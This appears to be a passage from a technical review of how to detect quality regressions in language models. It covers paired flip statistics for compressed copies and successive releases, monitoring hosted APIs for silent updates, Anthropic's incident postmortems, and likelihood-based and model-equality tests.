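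Kübler and colleagues count a copy as significantly worse than the original if any one of the three tests finds a loss. This copy meets that standard with a loss of only 0.11 points, but they don't discuss it. It may be a false alarm, since the copy with 8-bit weights and 8-bit activations is more heavily compressed yet shows no such loss on GPQA. But the team also ran a copy with 8-bit weights on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, and scored its answers by how closely their wording matched reference answers. It lost 1.0 point, with a p-value of 0.0014. The copy may have a slight defect that the main suite was too coarse to measure properly.

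### How firm is the 0.3-point result?

According to the paper's abstract, the method can confidently attribute losses as small as 0.3% to real degradation. The evidence for this comes from the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, which had 453 negative flips and 395 positive ones. Its pooled p-value of 0.025 is below the usual threshold, but that is weaker evidence than "confidently" suggests.

The decision rule is one problem because it allows a false positive rate of up to 15%. To keep the rate at 5%, each test would need a threshold of about 0.017. The 0.29-point loss would then no longer be significant, although the doubtful 0.11-point loss still would be.

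Seven of the 13 versions have pooled p-values below 0.05, but only six would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The seventh, the version with the 0.29-point loss, would narrowly remain significant under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sets a threshold of 0.027. A two-sided test of that loss would give a p-value of 0.050 before any correction, and the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from almost zero to 0.57 points.

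With this flip rate, the pooled one-sided test would detect a true loss of 0.36 points 80% of the time and a true loss of 0.29 points about 64% of the time. The experiment was therefore close to the limit of what it could reliably detect, where losses that reach significance tend to be overestimates.

It seems more likely than not that the 8-bit cache caused a small real loss in the 70B model. The same cache clearly harmed the 8B model, including on MMLU-Pro, and that benchmark accounts for 56 of the 70B model's 58 extra negative flips. But the smallest loss with strong evidence in the paper is 0.61 points, for the 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations, where the flips split 485 to 362 (p = 0.000013). This is still much smaller than the losses an unpaired comparison could reliably detect.

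The four null runs are too few to show how often the method raises false alarms. Even if the true rate were 15%, four independent runs would produce no false alarm about half the time. These four weren't fully independent, since they shared a baseline, and all used the same 8B model. Estimating a 5% rate with a standard error of 1 point would take about 475 independent null comparisons. The mathematics and the simulations support the claim that each test limits false alarms to 5%. The reruns are more useful for finding faults in the testing setup and for measuring how many flips to expect.

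### Are flips themselves a sign of damage?

Kübler and colleagues wrote partly in response to *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), in which Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested six ways of storing models at lower precision on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should be a drop-in replacement for the original, so developers should report both its accuracy and how much its behaviour has changed, measured by flips or by the change in its word probabilities.

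They also explain why so many flips can leave accuracy nearly unchanged. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. In a 4-bit copy of Llama2-70B, 5.0% of the original's correct answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of its incorrect ones. MMLU questions have four options, so roughly a third of the changed wrong answers should become right by chance.

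Those rates can still produce a detectable loss. Suppose the original gets 6,000 of 10,000 questions right. About 300 correct answers would become wrong. If a third of the changed wrong answers landed on the correct option, about 176 would become right. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 points, which Dutta and colleagues would call negligible, but a paired test would give very strong evidence of a decline. Kübler and colleagues similarly criticize the 2-point threshold as arbitrary and say it ignores estimation error.

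Dutta and colleagues' strongest evidence that flips matter comes from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores 80 two-part conversations out of 10. All six compressed copies of Llama2-70B scored lower than the original. The 4-bit copy just mentioned scored 7.02, compared with 7.43 for the original. They also read the answers and found mistakes that had not shown up in the benchmarks. For example, they judged that only the original correctly explained what happens to a satellite's orbit when the satellite slows down.

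Some of the smaller models improved, though. One compressed copy of Llama2-13B rose from 6.52 to 6.86, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. If noise can add about 0.35 points to one model's score, it is hard to be sure that a 0.41-point fall in another's is real. The six falls are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all six comparisons use the same score for the original.

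Kübler and colleagues point out that repeat runs of the original model differ on 1.3% to 2.8% of questions, and that flip rates don't distinguish copies that lose accuracy from those that don't. The 8B copy in FP8 flipped 8.7% of answers with no loss of accuracy, because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out (1,095 to 1,106). The 8-bit cache flipped 9.0% and caused a clear loss. On the 70B model, the copy that lost 0.61 points had a flip rate of 4.2%, below the 5% that Dutta and colleagues describe as significant.

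Kübler and colleagues are right that a flip rate can't show whether a model has become worse. But Dutta and colleagues concede much of this, calling flips "only a warning" that behaviour differs. Kübler and colleagues also treat Dutta and colleagues' 5% figure as a pass-or-fail rule, which the original paper doesn't clearly propose. The FP8 copy flipped more than three times as many answers as any of the null runs, so it had changed even though its accuracy had not fallen. Kübler and colleagues also object that there is no principled null hypothesis for flips. No theory gives the expected number of flips, but it can be measured with null runs.

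Later work by Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), *Displacement Is Not Direction*, supports this division. They tested 69 compressed copies of two newer models on coding, mathematics and other tasks. For each copy, they measured KL divergence, which summarises how far its next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. Across all the copies, higher divergence went with lower scores (correlations of −0.72 for one model and −0.86 for the other). Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. In this group, divergence still correlated with the number of flipped answers (0.94 and 0.55), but it was a poor guide to whether the flips were mostly losses.

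Those near-zero correlations may instead have arisen because the closest copies differ so little in quality that their benchmark scores are mostly noise, in which case no measure could rank them correctly. Each group also had only 16 or 17 copies, and the researchers originally set the group boundaries where the correlation stopped being significant. They got similar results when they instead selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, but that also leaves little real variation to explain.

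### Dropping the questions that never flip

Kübler and colleagues also tested their advice to drop questions that are unlikely to flip. They ran the original 8B model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 on a version of MMLU-Pro in which the model writes out its answer. The model was right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. They removed these questions and checked how many flips remained for two compressed copies of the model.

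| | All 12,032 questions | Reduced set | Flips kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 2,472 flips (20.5%) | 2,116 flips (31.1%) | 86% |
| 8-bit cache | 1,864 flips (15.5%) | 1,662 flips (24.4%) | 89% |

Removing 5,604 questions from 12,032 should leave 6,428, but the paper reports 6,807 and calculates its flip rates from that number. The discrepancy of 379 questions doesn't change the overall findings.

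If the lost flips had the same ratio of negative to positive as the rest, the reduced set would weaken the evidence, measured in standard errors, by only 6% to 7%. Dropping the same number of questions at random would weaken it by about 25%. However, the method first requires ten runs of the full test, or about 120,000 answers. Each later version needs about 5,200 fewer answers, so the total falls only after about 23 versions. The method would suit a developer who tests many compressed copies of one model.

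The same net loss also produces a larger difference in averages on the reduced set. A net loss of 100 questions is 0.8 percentage points on the full test but 1.5 on the reduced one, so an equivalence margin chosen for the full test would be too strict on the reduced set. The evaluator can convert the result back by dividing the net loss by the full test's 12,032 questions, but this assumes that the removed questions would have shown no net change.

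That assumption could hide the most worrying kind of failure. A question the original always answers correctly can only flip negatively, so if it is removed, the evaluator will never see the new version fail on it. The reduced set lost 356 flips for the 4-bit copy and 202 for the 8-bit cache, and the paper doesn't report how many of them were negative. Keeping a random sample of the stable questions would provide some protection against missing these failures, with little extra testing.

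## Successive releases and hosted models over time

Kübler and colleagues knew exactly what they had changed when they compressed a model, but a new release usually combines new training data, new training methods and sometimes a different model size. A paired comparison can measure the release's total effect on a set of questions, but it can't show which change caused that effect.

### Losses behind a higher average

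*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared six pairs of successive open-weight models on two multiple-choice tests, two mathematics tests and two programming tests. For each question, the study took one answer from each version at temperature zero, then counted the negative flips.

The table shows five of the six pairs on 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. It leaves out Llama 2 to Llama 3, which Sheng and Lu treat separately because the new model is much stronger. The numbers of questions gained are approximate because they come from rounded changes in accuracy.

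| Update | Old version correct | Lost | Gained | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | 1,245 | 365 | 428 | +2.1 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 951 | 277 | 259 | −0.6 points |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | 826 | 234 | 288 | +1.8 points |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | 999 | 274 | 520 | +8.2 points |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | 880 | 217 | 643 | +14.2 points |

Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 but got 365 questions wrong that Qwen2.5 had got right. About 26% of answers flipped, compared with about 13% for the most heavily affected working copy of the 8B model in the compression experiments. The flips still favoured Qwen3 by a statistically significant margin (p ≈ 0.03). The small decline for Llama 3.1 is well within the noise.

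Sheng and Lu report the negative flip rate as a share of the questions that the old version got right, not of all questions. All five updates got between 25% and 29% of those questions wrong, although their changes in average accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +14.2 points. Random guessing may explain much of this loss. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and Mistral v0.2 got only 28% of them right. If it could reliably answer some questions and guessed at random on the rest, nearly 30% of its correct answers would have been correct by chance. A new version would get most of those questions wrong even if it could still answer everything that v0.2 answered reliably.

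The losses vary much more between benchmarks. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, Qwen3 got wrong only 31 of the 1,196 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly. On the harder MATH test, Mistral v0.3 got wrong 248 of the 449 questions that its predecessor had answered correctly, even though its average rose by 1.8 points. A developer whose product relied on those correct answers would have had good reason to keep the old version.

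A model's average accuracy can also rise while the model becomes easier to confuse. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) tested a classifier that decides how two sentences are logically related. Retraining raised its accuracy from 46% to 73%. But when extra spaces were inserted into 7,513 examples that both versions had classified correctly, the old version kept its answer 69% of the time and the new version only 45%. Both versions are BERT-family models, an older kind of language model that assigns labels instead of writing answers, so this result doesn't indicate how often chat models have the same problem.

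### Predicting which questions regress

If developers could predict negative flips, they could send the risky questions to a human reviewer or back to the old version. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including the new version's confidence in its answer and measures of how far its word probabilities had moved from the old version's. They scored each sign by how often it ranked a lost question as riskier than a kept one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

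The new version's low confidence was a good sign of negative flips on MMLU-Pro, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85. On MATH, adding a measure of how much the two versions' probabilities differed improved the ranking for three of the five updates. Measures comparing the two versions also helped most often on the programming tests, but one of those tests, HumanEval, had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update, too few for a reliable comparison. No sign worked best across all tests and updates, and combining the comparison measures rarely beat the best single one.

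Those scores cover only questions that the old version got right, and a developer normally doesn't know which questions those are once the model is in use. Across all questions, the confidence scores on MMLU-Pro fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. Their best result was a 1.8-point gain in Gemma 2's accuracy on HumanEval, which is only three of 164 questions, and they chose the warning sign after seeing the results. Sending a question back can also replace a correct new answer with an incorrect old one, so a developer would need to test the rule on fresh questions before using it.

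### One answer or ten

Comparing one answer from each version at temperature zero can't distinguish a real regression from an unstable answer. Suppose the old version gives the correct option a probability of 51% and its main rival 49%, and the update reverses those figures. The answer flips from right to wrong, although the model has hardly changed. If the probability of the correct option instead falls from 95% to 55%, the answer stays right and the test doesn't detect the drop.

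Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, addresses this by asking each version every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The analysis adapts the Reliable Change Index, which Jacobson and Truax introduced in 1991 to judge whether an individual therapy patient had changed by more than measurement error. For each question,

RCI = (*p*_new − *p*_old)/S_diff,

where each *p* is the share of the ten answers that are correct. S_diff is the standard error of the difference, which combines the two versions' measurement errors:

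S_diff = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²), with SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*).

SD is the spread of *p* across questions. The reliability, *r*, comes from repeatedly splitting the ten answers into two sets of five and checking how closely the sets agree. Cacioli counts a question as reliably changed if its RCI is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Cacioli compared successive Llama and Qwen releases on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions, 500 each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen2.5. About 79% of questions showed no reliable change between the Llama versions, and 72% showed none between the Qwen versions. Qwen3 did reliably better than Qwen2.5 on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254. The paper gives inconsistent counts of reliably changed questions for Llama, 426 in some places and 591 in others.

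The threshold is too low for many questions. S_diff is 0.085 for the Llama pair, so a change of two correct answers in ten counts as reliable. But if both versions had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their scores would differ by at least two answers about half the time. Even at a 10% chance, they would do so about a quarter of the time. The threshold is low because the formula uses one average error for the whole test, and most questions were so easy or so hard that their answers barely varied. Cacioli acknowledges this simplification but considers it conservative, because even more changes counted as reliable when the error could vary with difficulty, though this doesn't remove the false alarms on questions of medium difficulty.

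Cacioli also compared the counts with chance by shuffling the version labels. The resulting limits, 229 changes in one direction for Llama and 299 for Qwen, match those from a shuffle that keeps the size of every change and randomizes only its direction. If Cacioli shuffled the labels this way, the test can show whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but not whether noise could have produced so many changes. A null comparison, between the old version's answers and another ten from the same version, would test for noise directly.

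Many questions still showed real changes. Cacioli excluded questions that showed no change because their scores were at the floor or ceiling, which left 952 for the Llama pair. About 300 of these changed by four or more answers out of ten. Noise would have produced only about 110 changes that large, even if both versions had a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. For Qwen, the equivalent figures are about 470 observed and 75 from noise.

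The changes also differed by subject. Between Llama 3 and 3.1, more physics questions deteriorated than improved, while the other three subjects had net gains. Between the Qwen versions, only law had a net decline. Random variation in the answers would not favour losses in one subject, so these patterns are better evidence of real change than the classifications of individual questions.

Cacioli compared the Llama results with single answers at temperature zero. The single answers flipped on 329 questions, but 83 of those (25%) showed no reliable change over ten answers. Those 83 are about 5% of the more than 1,500 unchanged questions, not 25% as the paper's abstract states. The single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that Cacioli classed as reliably changed, though some of those were probably noise.

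Ten answers per question are enough to estimate the average difference well and to flag questions where performance may have changed, but not to judge most questions individually. To detect a drop in the success rate on one question from 80% to 50%, with 80% power, an evaluator needs roughly 40 answers from each version. These should be new answers, because a question that stood out in the first round probably did so partly by chance.

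### Testing particular risks

Developers who use a model for one purpose may care about only a few kinds of failure. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) propose in *Test Before You Deploy* that these developers write explicit requirements for each kind, such as a 95% pass rate on database code and correctly formatted output every time, and reject any update that violates one.

One study tested seven of Anthropic's Claude models on 25 prompts covering login functions, data validation and structured output, running each prompt three to five times through the Claude website. Database and login functions remained stable from one model to the next, but tasks that required JSON often went wrong. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early, and some models added explanations when the prompt asked for only code.

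Any of these could break a program that reads the output automatically, even if a person would consider the answer correct. Chishti and colleagues conclude that testing by category reveals regressions that overall correctness scores hide. Their examples make this plausible, but they report neither failure counts nor an overall score for comparison. A few runs also can't show that a task is stable, since a function that fails 20% of the time will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time.

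In one case, they saw a model's results change while its name stayed the same. Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe encoding. Sonnet 4.5's output was stable on both days. They suspect a silent change to Anthropic's infrastructure. Sonnet 4.5's stability makes a fault in their tests less likely, but ordinary variation between answers could also explain a single failure.

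### Models that change under the same name

Most users reach commercial models through an API, a connection that lets their software send prompts to the provider's computers. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users see but the provider doesn't publicly disclose it. The provider might retrain the model, or it might change a safety filter, the standing instructions that accompany every prompt, or the rule for choosing which model handles a request.

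A provider can change the model behind an alias, a general name that points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind its deepseek-chat alias several times since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that all also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list showing which version each alias currently used. None gave outsiders enough information to verify that the model they reached was the one in the provider's safety report. Six of the nine had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or might discourage outside testing.

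Concern about changing models became widespread in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. Cacioli quotes the paper's finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. Chishti and colleagues quote its finding that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

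Critics pointed out that the first published prime-number test contained only primes. A model that always answered "prime" would score 100%, and one that always answered "composite" would score zero, so a large fall could reflect a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability. The researchers later added an equal number of composite numbers, and the 84% and 51% come from that version. A model that always gives the same answer would score 50% on the balanced test, about the same as the June result.

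The study is also weaker evidence of silent updates than people often assume. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that it compared explicitly different versions. It showed that a new release could behave very differently from the old one, not that OpenAI had altered a model while keeping its version fixed. Chishti and colleagues, however, describe the fall in working code as happening without a version change.

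### A fixed model as the control

A before-after-control-impact design can help distinguish a change in a hosted model from a change in the test. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the hosted model and a fixed control model at the same times, then checks whether the gap between their scores changes. The control might be an open-weight model that the evaluator runs with the same files, software, hardware and settings throughout.

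In this invented example, a second AI model grades the answers to 1,000 questions:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 70.0% | 67.0% | −3.0 points |
| Fixed control | 60.0% | 58.5% | −1.5 points |
| Gap | 10.0 points | 8.5 points | −1.5 points |

The hosted model's score fell by 3 points, and the unchanged control's fell by 1.5, perhaps because the grader's provider updated the grader and made it stricter. If the stricter grading affected both models equally, only the remaining 1.5 points of the hosted model's drop could be due to a change in the model itself.

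Suppose 10% of the hosted model's scores and 3% of the control's flip between the two runs. Without the control, the 3-point loss is about three standard errors from zero and looks significant. If the two models' flips are unrelated, the change in the gap between the models has a standard error of √((0.10 + 0.03)/1,000), or 1.14 points. The 1.5-point loss that remains after subtracting the control's change is 1.3 standard errors from zero, which is not significant.

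Unlike a control river, which often reduces noise, a control model usually adds some, because pairing has already removed differences in difficulty and the random changes in the control's answers are mostly unrelated to those in the hosted model's. Evaluators include a control to correct for changes that affect both models, such as a new grader or a bug in the scoring program. The control adds little noise if the evaluator can make its answers almost perfectly repeatable.

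Running the test on many dates makes the result more precise. If the evaluator runs it on ten dates before the suspected change and ten dates after, and the random variation is independent from date to date, the standard error falls from 1.14 to 0.36 points. The evaluator should treat each date's gap as one observation, because answers from the same day may share a server problem. The questions are the same on every date, so the result still applies most directly to those questions.

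A fixed control model on the evaluator's own computer can't show whether a change in a hosted model came from the provider's servers or from the model itself. If the hosted model is open-weight, a second provider's copy is a useful additional control. If only one copy changes, the cause is probably that provider rather than the published model. The second provider may also update its copy without notice, so it can't replace the fixed control.

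Evaluators need to start collecting data before they suspect a problem, because without earlier results they have no original gap to compare with. If they search a long series of results for the date with the largest drop, then test that drop as though they had chosen the date in advance, they will get many false alarms.

### What monitoring has found

Running a full benchmark every hour is expensive, so Chauvin and colleagues instead sent the single letter "x" to each hosted model and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first token of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared each day's average with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the shift was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the usual level for that service.

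Researchers monitored 189 services from ten providers for varying periods over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to remain fixed because the original files don't change. The researchers found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, but they monitored these for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so the true rate could still be about 0.4 changes per service per year.

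No independent record confirms the 37 changes. The researchers asked some of the providers about them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from a change in hardware or software, and it doesn't measure quality. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the displayed tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in how the service converted tokens to text.

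*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also treats monitoring as a yes-or-no question about whether a model has changed. A cheap test of this kind is most useful for deciding when to run a paired benchmark. If the evaluator has saved answers from before the change, the benchmark can then show whether the model has become worse.

Only 23% of the working services that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities that their method needs. For services that do, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Asking 100 algebra questions every hour instead would cost about $332 a year, and in the researchers' laboratory tests that approach was slightly worse at detecting small changes.

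### Quality losses that developers' evaluations missed

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September that year. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could remove the most likely next word from consideration. Users complained from early August, but Anthropic had trouble telling their complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. The company says that its evaluations missed the problem and that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations".

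The routing bug shows how hard such problems are to detect from an average. At first it affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If all of those requests had failed, average accuracy would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. If the wrong server had lowered the chance of a correct answer by 20 points, the average would have fallen by 0.16 points. At a flip rate of 10%, detecting that drop would take about 300,000 questions.

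In the worst hour on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of requests. Under the same assumption, the average score would have fallen by 3.2 points, a drop that could be detected with about 770 questions. But the questions would have to reach the same servers as users' requests during that hour. Anthropic has since said that it will run evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Misrouted requests were also clustered, because once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages were likely to go there too. An evaluator who asked hundreds of questions in a few long conversations might therefore have missed the problem or overestimated it. Asking each question in a separate conversation gives a better estimate of the average user's experience, though some users will still fare much worse than average.

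A specific check can detect some faults better than a larger benchmark. Answers to English questions should almost never contain stray Thai characters, so even a few cases are strong evidence of a bug. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after the incident.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described another set of problems, which affected the company's programming assistant, Claude Code. In March, Anthropic had reduced the assistant's default amount of reasoning before answering, and a separate bug had repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning from some conversations. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to write shorter replies.

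None of these changes affected the API, so an outside monitor using the API would have missed them. Anthropic's own tests also used a different version from the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard for the company's engineers to reproduce, and one of the experiments hid the bug in most sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same public version as customers.

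The instruction to write shorter replies had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and measured the effect of each on a wider range of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. The post doesn't give the number of questions or a standard error, and the 3% figure may be an overestimate because it was selected from several evaluations for showing a problem. But chance is a less likely explanation when two models show the same drop, and removing single lines gives much better evidence about the cause than comparing two complete releases would.

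## Which measurements detect a change, and what they mean

Most of the comparisons so far marked each answer right or wrong. These scores are easy to interpret, but they discard much of what a model produces. An evaluator can also grade answers on a scale, measure the probabilities the model assigns to them, compare their wording, ask a judge to choose between them, or examine the model's internal calculations. Some of these methods can detect much smaller changes than right-or-wrong scores can, but it is often harder to tell what those changes mean for users.

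### Graded scores

Tasks such as summarizing an article have no single right answer, so the scorer gives each answer a grade, for example between 0 and 1. Kübler and colleagues advise against converting these grades to right-or-wrong scores with a cut-off, or just counting which version got the higher grade on each question, because both methods lose information. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 is stronger evidence of damage than a fall from 0.60 to 0.59, but each adds one loss to the count. With a cut-off at 0.5, an answer whose grade falls from 0.95 to 0.55 is still scored as right.

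They instead use the permutation test from their reasoning-model experiment. If the versions are equally good, each paired difference could as easily have had the opposite sign. Suppose the new version scored lower on all four questions of a tiny test. There are 16 possible combinations of signs, and only the observed one gives such a large average loss, so the p-value is 1/16, or about 6%. A longer test has too many combinations to list, so the computer draws *m* of them at random, counts the number *b* with an average loss at least as large as the observed one, and calculates

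p = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1).

Kübler and colleagues compared the three approaches on TruthfulQA, the test they graded by similarity of wording. The original 8B Llama model scored 59.2 out of 100.

| Compressed copy | Change in score | p, permutation test | p, cut-off at 0.5 | p, count of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | −4.0 points | 0.00001 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| 8-bit weights | −1.0 point | 0.0014 | 0.047 | 0.0018 |

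All six p-values are below 5%. But if TruthfulQA had been one of ten tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.5%, the cut-off would have missed both losses and the count of wins would have missed the larger one. The 4-bit copy may have lost a lot on relatively few questions, and a count of wins doesn't measure the size of each loss. The 8-bit copy's p-value implies a standard error of about 0.34 points, so the permutation test would detect a true loss of about 0.8 points four times out of five.

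The result still depends on what the grade measures. A truthful answer in unusual words scores badly on this scale, so a copy that had only become wordier would appear to have gotten worse.

### The probability of the correct answer

When the model's whole answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, the evaluator can score it by the probability the model gives the correct letter, instead of sampling an answer. A version that gives the correct letter a probability of 70% scores 0.70, which is the average it would reach over endless repeated answers, so the score contains no prediction noise.

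In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, this reduces the variance of one model's score by two thirds, from 1/4 to 1/12. Repeated sampling could approach that reduction but never exceed it.

Using probabilities instead of sampled answers can help more in a paired comparison, because prediction noise makes up more of the variance that remains after pairing. Suppose two versions' probabilities of answering correctly are each spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions and correlate at 0.95. The variance of the paired difference is about 0.342 with one sampled answer per question and about 0.008 with probabilities. On 1,000 questions, using probabilities lowers the minimum detectable difference from 5.2 percentage points to 0.8.

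This method also detects drops in the correct option's probability that are too small to change the answer at temperature zero. Users who run the model at that temperature wouldn't notice them.

The method fails when a model reasons before answering, because the probability of the final letter then depends on the reasoning before it. For example, a model might reason its way to the correct letter 70% of the time and then be almost certain of whichever letter it reached. After any one piece of reasoning, the correct letter's probability would be close to either 0 or 1, making it nearly as noisy as a sampled answer. To recover the 70%, the evaluator would have to average over many pieces of reasoning, which means going back to repeated answers. Making the model answer immediately would restore the precision, but users may never see the model work that way.

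Evaluators also can't always see the probabilities they need. Chauvin and colleagues found that hosted services that return probabilities give them only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If the correct letter isn't among them, the evaluator knows only that its probability was low.

### Likelihood and divergence on fixed text

An evaluator can give both versions the same existing text and record the probabilities each assigns to the next token at every position. Neither version generates text, so both predict each token from the same preceding text. A single page provides hundreds of paired measurements, though neighbouring positions aren't independent.

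The simplest summary is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that a version gave to the token that actually came next. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

KL = Σ *p*_old × ln(*p*_old/*p*_new).

It is zero when the two versions give identical probabilities. Unlike most paired differences, it has no sign, so it can't distinguish an improvement from a decline. These invented examples have only two possible answers:

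| Probability of the correct answer, old to new | Most likely answer | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 51% to 49% | Changes from right to wrong | 0.0008 |
| 95% to 55% | Stays right | 0.41 |
| 55% to 95% | Stays right | 0.69 |

The only change that produces a wrong answer at temperature zero has by far the smallest divergence, and the change with the largest divergence is an improvement. This helps explain why Nikolić and colleagues found that, among compressed copies very close to the original, divergence tracked the number of flips but not the change in score.

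Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used KL divergence to identify the tokens on which two models disagreed most. The method found these tokens, but most of the disagreements were about formatting.

Log-likelihood does show which version is better, but only at predicting the text in question. A version trained further on conversations may get worse at predicting encyclopedia articles but better at answering questions. Both measures need the probabilities of specified tokens, and token-by-token comparisons require that the versions divide text into the same tokens. The measures therefore suit developers and users of open-weight models better than customers of a hosted service.

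### Do two sets of answers come from the same model?

Someone who can see only a hosted model's answers can still test whether the model has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from a reference model and from the hosted one. They compare answers to the same prompt position by position and record the share of positions with the same token. Averaging these shares within and between the two sets gives a distance:

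D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new).

Suppose two answers from the same version match at 12% of positions on average, while an old answer and a new one match at 10%. Then D = 0.12 + 0.12 − 0.20 = 0.04. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal, so D would be close to zero. Shuffling answers between the sets shows how large D can become by chance.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked (altered so that their text carries a hidden statistical pattern). With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing a 16-bit copy from the 32-bit original. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages.

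"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 hosted copies of Llama models from nine providers in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had released. Three of the 11 passed on Wikipedia passages and failed only on programming or general instruction prompts, so a test with one kind of prompt can miss a change. The paper discloses that co-author Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers. All of Together AI's copies passed.

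The distance was only a moderate guide to quality. On HumanEval, it explained about 39% of the variation in the size of the accuracy gaps (R² = 0.392). One hosted copy wrote plausible but incorrect programs, while a 4-bit copy of the same model wrote nonsense. Their answers were far apart, although both were less than 10% accurate.

In later work, Chauvin and colleagues instead compare first-token probabilities, using the same one-letter prompt, "x", that they use for monitoring. To compare two sets of requests, they average each token's log-probability within each set, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average those differences across tokens. The p-value again comes from shuffling requests between the two sets.

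The method's sensitivity was measured on 290 altered copies of five open-weight models. Some copies were fine-tuned, and others had random noise added or some of their weights removed. Each score in the table is how often a method rated an altered copy as more different from the original than another run of the original. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Score (95% interval) | Tokens per test |
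|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 0.92 (0.86–0.96) | 48 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.88 (0.80–0.94) | 220,000 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.67 (0.61–0.73) | 49,000 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the evidence that first-token probabilities cost much less is stronger than the evidence that they are more sensitive. The difference in sensitivity was clearer when the researchers removed weights. Gao and colleagues' test reliably detected the change only when half the weights were missing, the algebra questions when a sixteenth were missing, and first-token probabilities when about a thousandth were missing.

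They could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and makes smaller changes, was hard to detect with any method. In one small model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step.

Reading only the first token can also miss some changes. A provider could make the model stop writing sooner during busy periods without affecting how its answers begin. It could also recognise the "x" requests and send them to an unchanged copy, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if it were caught would discourage this.

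### Side-by-side judgement

For open-ended tasks, the evaluator can show a person or another AI model both versions' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The comparison should be blind, meaning the judge doesn't know which version wrote which answer.

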